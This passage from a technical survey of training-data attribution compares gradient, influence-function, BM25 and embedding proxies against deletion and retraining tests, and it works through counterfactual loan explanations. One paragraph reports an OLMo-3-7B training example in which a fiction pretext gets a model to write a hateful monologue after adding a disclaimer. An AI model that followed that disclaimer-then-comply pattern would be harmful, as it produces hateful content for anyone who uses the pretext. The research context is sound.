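Recall can fall with more repetition even if the proxy's estimates of the deletion effect get no worse. Documents that state the same fact can replace each other, so a proxy that gave each of 50 such documents a low score could correctly estimate the effect of deleting any one of them and still fail the benchmark. The amount of training per document also fell, because Yu and colleagues kept the total number of training steps roughly constant. They trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50.

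The *distractors* are one-line documents that copy the query's wording but describe a different function. When Yu and colleagues added one for every document about a queried function, EK-FAC's recall, averaged over the five levels of repetition, fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Embedding similarity ranked nearly every distractor written for a query above the documents that state the fact the query is about.

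Yu and colleagues treat the distractors as irrelevant, which is questionable. Each distractor ends in the correct answer to the query it imitates, so it trains the model to produce that answer after nearly the same words. With five or more documents per fact, the distractors lowered the model's accuracy from 100 percent to between 78 and 99 percent. Deleting a distractor could therefore change a prediction, and some of the high scores that count as errors in CATT may be correct. Settling this would require retraining without particular distractors, which Yu and colleagues did not do.

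### Why confident tokens almost disappear from the score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p$ over a document, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Yu and colleagues trace much of the gradient methods' poor recall to this loss. They compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gradients of the two for a single token are

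$$\nabla(-\ln p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\Big(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p\,(1-p)},$$

so the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p$ times the log-odds gradient. By the end of fine-tuning, the model may give a probability of 0.99 to the token that states the fact, which leaves it with a factor of 0.01. A filler word with a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5 and so gets 50 times as much weight.

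Averaging over the document weakens the signal further. The documents about functions have around 250 tokens, and only a few of those tokens state the value. Since the gradient for a layer is a sum over tokens, a document's score splits into one term per token. Yu and colleagues kept only the ten largest terms.

In one model with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the ordinary gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six gradient methods and all the tasks, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The sorting rules remained hard even with both changes, and EK-FAC reached an average recall of only 0.55 on them.

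The distractors caused trouble partly because they are short, at about 12 tokens each, and averaging token scores favours short documents. Summing the scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44, even with the ordinary loss.

The factor $1-p$ measures how far the model is from predicting the token with certainty, so it corresponds to the residual in linear regression. If a model has memorised a document, the residual is close to zero and the leverage is close to one. The exact formula for the deletion effect divides the residual by one minus the leverage, so the two small values can largely cancel. The influence function lacks this leverage correction, so it gives the document a low score. Using log-odds removes the factor $1-p$, which may help by undoing this error, although a neural network need not follow the linear formula.

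### Deleting the retrieved examples

Yu and colleagues checked the log-odds change by retraining on another dataset, FTRACE-TREX, which has about 1.56 million short training examples and annotations marking which ones state each queried fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, and chose 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they deleted the 11,522 examples that ranked highest for these facts, then repeated the fine-tuning from the original model. They used eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25 and the annotated examples. Models retrained on all the data answered 86 percent of the 50 facts correctly on average.

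| How the deleted examples were chosen | Annotated examples among them | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Gradient dot product, usual loss | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds and top tokens | 18% | 23 |
| TRAK, usual weighting | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, usual loss | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top tokens | 28% | 46 |

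Deleting every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered the score by only 9 points. BM25 found most of these examples, but deleting its selection lowered the score far less than deleting EK-FAC's, which contained relatively few of them. Yu and colleagues add that *TRAK* (2023) had reported the same pattern on this dataset when comparing BM25 with the TRAK method. Most of the examples that a reader would accept as the source of a fact are therefore not needed for the model to answer correctly.

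Instead, the gradient methods seem to have found some examples that teach the general pattern of answers to a type of question. After the most damaging deletion, accuracy on other facts of the same types fell by 14 points, compared with 1 point after deleting the annotated examples. Accuracy on facts of other types hardly changed. Some of the 46-point fall is therefore broader forgetting, though most of it is specific to the 50 facts.

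Almost all the improvement came from log-odds, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. The test removes about 230 examples per fact at once, so it doesn't show whether any method can find one or two examples that would change an answer.

### Training without a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues began with retraining rather than adding it later as a check. They identified the sentences with a certain property in a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences. They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences appear to matter as a group for these queries. Finally, the team checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

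The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large number of facts. Each query came with a wrong counterpart, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the wrong one, a training sentence $z$ received the difference between its two influence scores,

$$I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-),$$

which should cancel whatever the two sentences have in common.

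With the largest corpus, the best influence method reached 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars", where only some quantifiers can follow "there are". It reached at most 51 percent for the word order of questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation. For reflexives such as "himself", it reached 30 percent. For facts, the best results were 35 percent with this corpus and 26 percent with a separate model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

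BM25 scored 100 percent on reflexives because subtracting the two sentences' scores leaves only the words that differ, which here are the reflexives. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so a sentence that mentions France but not Paris scores about as well as one that mentions both.

Most of the high-scoring sentences without the grammatical property were still related to it. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" fits with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each fact mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent had no finite verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame their normalisation of the gradients, which gives a single name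 more weight in a very short text. A few sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, for example by calling another city the capital of Germany.

This count can score a sentence as a miss even though removing it may have affected the filtered model. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out a fact, they removed sentences that named both of its entities and many that named only one, unless that entity was very common. The filtered model therefore shows the effect of losing both kinds of sentence, but the count accepts only those that name both entities.

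Noise is a more serious problem for the facts. Each model was trained only once, and the two models saw their data in different orders. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, 261 were correct before filtering and wrong afterwards. But accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so roughly 158 others must have changed from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by reduced competition, as when removing sentences about Warsaw makes "Prague" a more likely answer for the Czech Republic. Seed noise would also cause changes in both directions. Some of the 261 facts may therefore not depend on the removed sentences, in which case no proxy could find their source among those sentences.

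### One more training step

The tail-patch test replaces retraining with a single training step. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They took a separate step from the finished model for each retrieved document and averaged the results. Li, Le and colleagues take one step on all the retrieved examples together, which is faster. For OLMo-3-7B, they used the top eight examples for each of 1,000 queries and measured how much the step raised the probability of the model's own response.

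They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, to rate how relevant the highest-ranked example was to the query, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Method | Judged relevance | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

Embedding similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but training on them helped the model much less. LoRIF was better on both measures, so relevance and effect don't have to conflict. The two columns measure different parts of each ranking, since the judge saw only the top example and the extra training step used eight.

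The tail-patch test is biased toward gradient methods because the gradient dot product approximates the effect of the extra training step that the test measures. A method that estimates this product well should therefore do well in the test, regardless of how well it predicts the effect of deletion. The test also cannot detect the influence of examples that the model already fits perfectly, such as the second item in the earlier two-item example, because another step on them changes nothing.

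To justify using the test on large models, Li, Le and colleagues compared it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on GPT-2 small. Scores on the two rose together almost in a straight line across many versions of the gradient methods. Embedding similarity was furthest from that line, so the result gives the least support for using the test to compare embeddings with gradients.

Gradient-based scores and embedding similarity can select very different examples. For many OLMo-3-7B queries on sensitive subjects, LoGRA and LoRIF both ranked the same training example first. In it, a user asks for a hateful monologue under the pretext of fiction, and the response adds a disclaimer and then complies. The examples selected by embedding similarity were closer in topic but had a much smaller tail-patch effect. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model reuses the pattern of adding a disclaimer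 and complying. They did not retrain without the example, and it could also rank first for many queries only because its gradient is unusually large.

### What earlier comparisons counted as success

Several earlier studies favoured simple proxies. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) found that BM25 beat both TracIn and embedding similarity at tracing facts a model had learned during fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also beat TrackStar at retrieving documents that support a fact. Yu and colleagues cite another benchmark in which BM25 did worse than gradient methods, and a text-classification comparison in which simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions.

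Much of this disagreement comes from how success is defined. In fact-tracing evaluations, a proxy succeeds when it finds a document that states the fact. This favors BM25, because the query and the document usually share a name and BM25 gives rare names a high weight. In deletion tests, a proxy succeeds only if removing the documents it selects changes the model's answer. On FTRACE-TREX, with the same facts and training data, BM25 was best at finding documents that state the fact but lost to EK-FAC in the deletion test.

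BM25 has little basis for ranking documents when the query and the useful documents share no rare words, as in most of the grammatical patterns. The usual loss handicaps gradient methods in fact tracing. On CATT's functions without distractors, the gradient dot product's average recall rose from 0.07 to 1.00 when it used log-odds and the top ten tokens, so earlier comparisons with the usual loss may have understated how well gradients can find facts.

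The evidence against embeddings in language models covers only one type of embedding. Yu and colleagues and Li, Le and colleagues both used the last hidden state at the final token, and Anders and colleagues tested no embeddings. In the image experiments, the choice of encoder made a large difference, and an embedding trained to reproduce a gradient ranking did about as well as the gradients. None of these language-model experiments tried such an embedding.

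## Using a cheap proxy to produce a counterfactual explanation

In the fact-tracing tests, BM25 was best at finding documents that state a fact, but deleting other documents changed the model's answers more. Anyone who explains a prediction by listing training items should therefore state how those items are connected to it.

### Resemblance, sensitivity and dependence

Suppose the bank shows the refused applicant the records of seven past borrowers. The bank could mean that these borrowers resemble the applicant, that the model is sensitive to their records, or that the model would have approved the applicant if it had been trained without those records.

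Claiming that records resemble the query requires the least evidence. The records must be close to the query in an embedding that captures relevant features, and even records the model never trained on can meet this condition.

A finished model's prediction is sensitive to particular training records if training the model slightly more or less on them would change the prediction. Gradient similarity and influence functions estimate this sensitivity, and further training with and without the records can check the estimate. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensitivity from contribution, which is the effect the records had on the model during the original training.

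An explanation is counterfactual only if it claims that the decision depended on the records, meaning that the decision would have been different without them. Showing this requires models trained without those records.

Neither an item's similarity to the query nor the finished model's sensitivity to the item reliably shows how retraining without it would change the prediction. In the three-point regression, item A had the same input as the query, but deleting it had the smallest effect. In the two-item example, the finished model is not sensitive to the second item, yet retraining without it changes the prediction from 1 to 0.

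### From a shortlist to a checked set

The bank must first decide whether to delete the records or relabel them, and whether retraining repeats every step that used the data, including learning any embedding. It must also decide what counts as a change in the output, which for the applicant is a predicted probability of default that falls below 50 percent.

Next, one or more proxies produce a shortlist. Scores from a single trained model are risky for this because they can depend on the order of the training data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping the order of just two training images between runs. One image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Averaging scores over several models reduces this problem, and taking the top items from several proxies helps catch items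 that any one proxy would miss.

Deletion tests often consider only items with the query's label, as in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026). This shortens the search but can exclude useful candidates. In logistic regression, for example, an item with the opposite label supports the prediction if its geometry factor is negative.

The bank then retrains without the candidates. Ilyas and colleagues trained 20 models for each set they removed and tried up to eight set sizes per query. Explaining one prediction therefore took up to 160 models, in addition to those used to produce the ranking.

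Suppose the bank trains ten control models on all the records and ten models without the seven candidates, each with a new random seed. One of the ten control models approves the applicant, compared with eight of the ten trained without the candidates.

If the deletion had no effect, the nine approvals would be spread at random among the 20 runs. The chance that at least eight would be in the altered group is about 0.3 percent, so the records very probably matter. The size of the effect is less certain, since the approval rate rose by 70 percentage points with a 95 percent interval of about 27 to 86 points.

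A single approval after deletion would have been much weaker evidence, because about one control run in ten also approves the applicant. Trying many sets increases the risk of a false result, since each retraining is another chance for an accidental flip. The bank therefore shouldn't count the runs it used to choose a set as evidence for that set, and it needs new seeds for the final comparison.

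Panda and colleagues define influence through a similar comparison. A group of items is influential if one can easily tell from the output whether a model trained with or without it. When the outputs are normally distributed with the same spread in both cases, a single number is enough, the distance $\mu$ between the two averages in standard deviations. In the loan example, with $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

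$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(0.9)-\Phi^{-1}(0.2)\approx1.28+0.84=2.12.$$

The 0.9 is the share of control models that refuse, and the 0.2 is the share of altered models that still refuse. Panda and colleagues say that measuring $\mu$ directly takes hundreds of retrainings. Their method estimates $\mu$ from gradients collected during one run, so it is another proxy and its results need the same check.

Another control is to retrain the model repeatedly with seven randomly chosen records deleted. If most of the resulting models also approve the applicant, the decision is fragile, and there is no reason to single out the bank's seven candidates.

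Finally, the bank tries to shrink the set of removed records. It puts one record back, retrains several times, and leaves the record in the data if most models still approve. With ten runs per test, one pass through seven records takes 70 more trainings. Every record still in the set then seems necessary, although a different, smaller set may exist. The explanation can then give the approval rates with and without the records instead of stating that the bank would have approved.

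### Why adding up scores can miss the smallest set

A shortlist ranks items individually, but an explanation requires a set of items. For example, the one-parameter regression $y=\theta x$ from earlier could be trained on two identical items at (3, 3), called the twins, an outlier at (1, 3), and four items at (1, 0). The query is at $x=1$, and the decision changes if the prediction falls below 0.65.

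| Deleted items | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.913 |
| Outlier | 0.818 |
| One twin | 0.857 |
| Outlier and one twin | 0.692 |
| Both twins | 0.600 |
| Outlier and both twins | 0.000 |

Deleting any of the other four items raises the prediction. Adding up the exact effects of deleting the outlier and each twin individually gives a predicted value of 0.706 after all three deletions. This is above 0.65, so the method would report that no set changes the decision, even though deleting just the twins does.

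Huang and colleagues call this a failure without re-run, because it occurs when the analyst trusts the estimate without refitting. In this example, deleting all three items and refitting would reveal the mistake. In a failure with re-run, the analyst deletes the proposed items and refits, but the conclusion doesn't change.

Refitting without the points a method chose does not always reveal the method's mistake. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a slope of about −1, then added ten points far to the right, which made the overall slope 0.52. Deleting those ten points gives a slope of −0.99. Two methods that add up the effects of deleting individual points, one of them using the exact effects, each chose a mixture of points from both groups. Both predicted that the slope would stay positive, and it did after refitting without the chosen points.

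Adaptive search, which refits after each deletion, chose exactly the ten added points. Once some of them are deleted, the others no longer hide the effect of deleting the next one. But refitting can't correct a bad score at the first step. In another test, a single point at $x=y=1{,}000{,}000$ changed the slope from about −1 to nearly 1. The influence function ranked an ordinary point above it because the fitted line passed almost through the extreme point. Adaptive search failed when it used influence scores and succeeded when it used the exact effect of deleting each point.

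In the example with the twins, adaptive search deletes the outlier first, then one twin, then the other. Deleting all three changes the decision, but deleting only the twins is enough. The shrinking step corrects this by putting the outlier back into the data.

Hu and colleagues explain why a general guarantee is unlikely. Greedy search achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible effect if deletions never reduce the total effect and each deletion adds less to it as the deleted set grows. The twins violate the second condition, since deleting one lowers the prediction by 0.056 and then deleting the other lowers it by a further 0.257. Hu and colleagues also note that a related problem in linear regression is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

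Adaptive search also takes more computation. Computing the exact effect of removing each item from a neural network's training set would require retraining once per remaining item at every step. Hu and colleagues instead used influence scores averaged over five networks. Refitting all five after each deletion would still take 35 trainings to choose seven items, so they introduced shortcuts.

Exact search is possible in some simple models. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a method for a single regression coefficient. For the example with the twins, deleting a set $S$ lowers the prediction by

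$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ie_i}{\sum_{j\notin S}x_j^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the residual. A set can have a large effect because the numerator is large or because little remains in the denominator. The method gives each item the score $x_ie_i+\rho x_i^2$, takes the $k$ highest, computes the fraction for that set, and uses the result as the new $\rho$. It stops when the set no longer changes.

With $k=2$ and $\rho$ starting at 0, the outlier scores 2.09 and each twin scores 0.78, so the method first selects the outlier and one twin. Removing them lowers the prediction by 0.22. With $\rho=0.22$, each twin scores 2.77 and the outlier scores 2.31, so the method selects both twins instead. Removing them lowers the prediction by 0.31. Another round selects the same pair.

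Konrad and Kuschnig prove that this search always ends at the best set of size $k$ if the denominator stays positive. When there are other input variables, they first remove those variables' estimated effects and keep the estimates fixed during the search. A neural network's prediction doesn't have this simple form, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Summed scores can also fail when used to choose which items to keep. The 2026 paper *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* selected 500 to 5,000 images for training small image classifiers. Networks trained on the images with the highest summed scores had a higher test loss than networks trained on random images, partly because the selection could leave out entire classes.

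### What a failed search leaves open

If the bank finds no set that changes the decision, one may still exist. The proxy may have left a necessary record off the shortlist, or the search may have started with the wrong record. In the example with the twins, adaptive search fails when limited to two deletions, even though deleting both twins changes the decision.

Seed noise can also cause a test to miss a set. If deleting certain records would lead to approval in 60 percent of runs, a test with one run would miss that set 40 percent of the time.

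Even a thorough search tests few of the possible sets of records. A shortlist of 50 records contains 20,875 sets of up to three records. Testing each set with ten training runs would take over 200,000 runs and still leave records outside the shortlist untested.

A successful search therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest set, as Ilyas and colleagues say of their own results. Ruling out small sets requires a lower bound, and some of the methods that Huang and colleagues cite can provide one for least squares. If the search fails, the bank can report only which records it considered, how many it deleted at once, and how many models it trained.

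Finding a set that flips a prediction doesn't show that it is the only such set either. Yang and colleagues, who searched for small sets to delete, note that several different sets may each flip the same prediction. The relabelling results on fairness data also suggested this.

### Cheaper ways to check a set

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to develop checks that need less. Their methods can help decide which sets of training items to test with full retraining, but each method measures something slightly different.

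| Method | Question it answers for the applicant | Main computation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple final classifier | Would this classifier have approved me without the records, using features learned from all the data? | One network training, then refitting the classifier for each set | Exact for the simple classifier |
| Further training | Would the finished model change its decision if training continued without the records? | Extra training for each set and seed, plus controls | None for retraining from scratch |
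| Unlearning | Would a model trained to forget the records decide differently? | A shorter training run for each group | None for the methods tested |
| Sketching | Would the same training run, with the same random choices, have ended differently? | Many costly training runs in advance, then a quick estimate for each set | A bound on the error if training is stable |

#### A simple final classifier

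Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a neural network as usual, then use its last hidden layer as input to a simple classifier, such as a nearest-neighbour vote. Suppose the classifier decides a loan application by a vote of the five nearest past borrowers, and the outcomes for the nearest seven, in order, are default, default, repaid, default, default, repaid, repaid. The vote is four to one for refusal. Deleting the two nearest defaulters brings in the sixth and seventh borrowers, and the vote becomes three to two for approval.

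When a classifier decides by an unweighted vote among the nearest training items, deleting the nearest supporters of the decision first always gives the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. The classifier itself decides by embedding distance, so distance is not a proxy in this case.

Su and colleagues tested this on toxic-speech detection and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The nearest-neighbour method found a valid set for every query, with a median size of 211 items on the first task and 77.5 on the second. The influence-based methods of Yang and colleagues, applied to logistic regression on the same features, found a valid set for about 27 percent of the toxic-speech queries, with smaller median sizes of 33 and 51 items, and for under 1 percent of the sentence queries. These methods were designed for two classes, and the sentence task has three.

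The nearest-neighbour vote was about as accurate as the network used in these tests: about 1 percent more accurate on toxic speech and 0.8 percent less accurate on the sentence task. But the explanation applies to the vote, which can disagree with the network. The deleted items also helped train the features, which Su and colleagues don't relearn after deletion. A bank could use this method honestly if the vote made its decisions, though 211 records are too many for most applicants to check.

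#### Further training from the finished model

Someone who downloads a model often can't repeat its training, so Wei and colleagues propose further training as the reference. They continue training with and without an item and compare the results, as Bae and colleagues did to remove the non-convergence gap, and they average over random seeds. To leave an item out, they subtract a small multiple of its loss from the loss on every batch, so the result depends less on when the item would have appeared.

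Averaging over 10 to 20 seeds gave most of the benefit of averaging over 100. The gradient dot product often matched the effect of further training well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched it as closely as the dot product did at its best. All the methods did worse on the image and text models than on the tabular ones.

This reference measures sensitivity, not dependence, so it would miss the effect of the second item in the two-item example.

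#### Unlearning in place of retraining

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves more like one trained without certain data. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) apply it to image generators in *GUDA*. They train the model to treat images from the unwanted group as if they came from the remaining data, while keeping its behaviour on other images the same. They then measure how much less likely a generated image becomes under the altered model, using a standard lower bound on the log probability.

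One experiment on CIFAR-10 unlearned each of the ten classes in turn and compared the results with ten models retrained from scratch. For 2,048 generated pictures, unlearning took about 2 hours and retraining about 208 hours. Unlearning picked the same most influential class as retraining for 72.7 percent of the pictures. Average CLIP similarity to each class did so for 66.2 percent and took under a minute. Over the full ranking of classes, the Spearman correlation with retraining was only 0.265 for unlearning and 0.246 for CLIP.

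In a test with 16 artistic styles, unlearning gave the same top style as the reference models for 45.6 percent of pictures, compared with 33.8 percent for CLIP. The reference models were fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, so they show the effect of leaving a style out of fine-tuning, not what a model that had never seen the style would produce.

Murata and colleagues say their method does not certify deletion. The test also provides little evidence about sets of seven records, because each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images.

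#### Sketching the effects of deletion

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, aims to predict the result of deleting any small set without knowing the set or the query in advance. With all random choices fixed, the output depends only on how much weight each item loses. Expanding it around the original data gives

$$m_q(\theta(D_{-S}))\approx m_q(\theta(D))+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{i,j\in S}b_{ij}+\cdots$$

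The $a_i$ are additive scores of the kind that MAGIC computes. The $b_{ij}$ describe how items interact, so they can capture some of the effect of near-copies. But 50,000 items have 2.5 billion of these coefficients for a single query. Gunn avoids computing them separately by giving every item a random complex number and following how the parameters change when the items' weights change in those proportions. Repeating this with many sets of random numbers produces the sketches, which together give an estimate for any small set of items.

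The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order terms in the expansion shrink fast enough. Gunn found this pattern in a tiny language model trained on names. In one test, he deleted the 18 names containing the letter "x" and predicted the loss on "max" from 500 sketches. Including second- and third-order terms gave a better prediction than the additive terms alone, although he attributes some of the third-order accuracy to luck.

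The proof requires many more sketches than the experiment used. With the error parameter set to 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, its formula gives about 82,000 sketches, each a training run whose arithmetic takes more computation than usual. The error bound is 0.1 times a factor that depends on stability and on how many items are deleted. If 20 ordinary retrainings are enough to test one set, using that many sketches would save computation only for someone testing more than 4,000 sets.

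The two-item example shows why stability matters. After 50 training steps, MAGIC's additive estimate was −0.03 instead of −0.99, and even exact second- and third-order terms would bring it only to about −0.25. Sketching also predicts the outcome of only one run, so to estimate a rise in approvals from one run in ten to eight in ten, the bank would need a separate collection of sketches for each seed.
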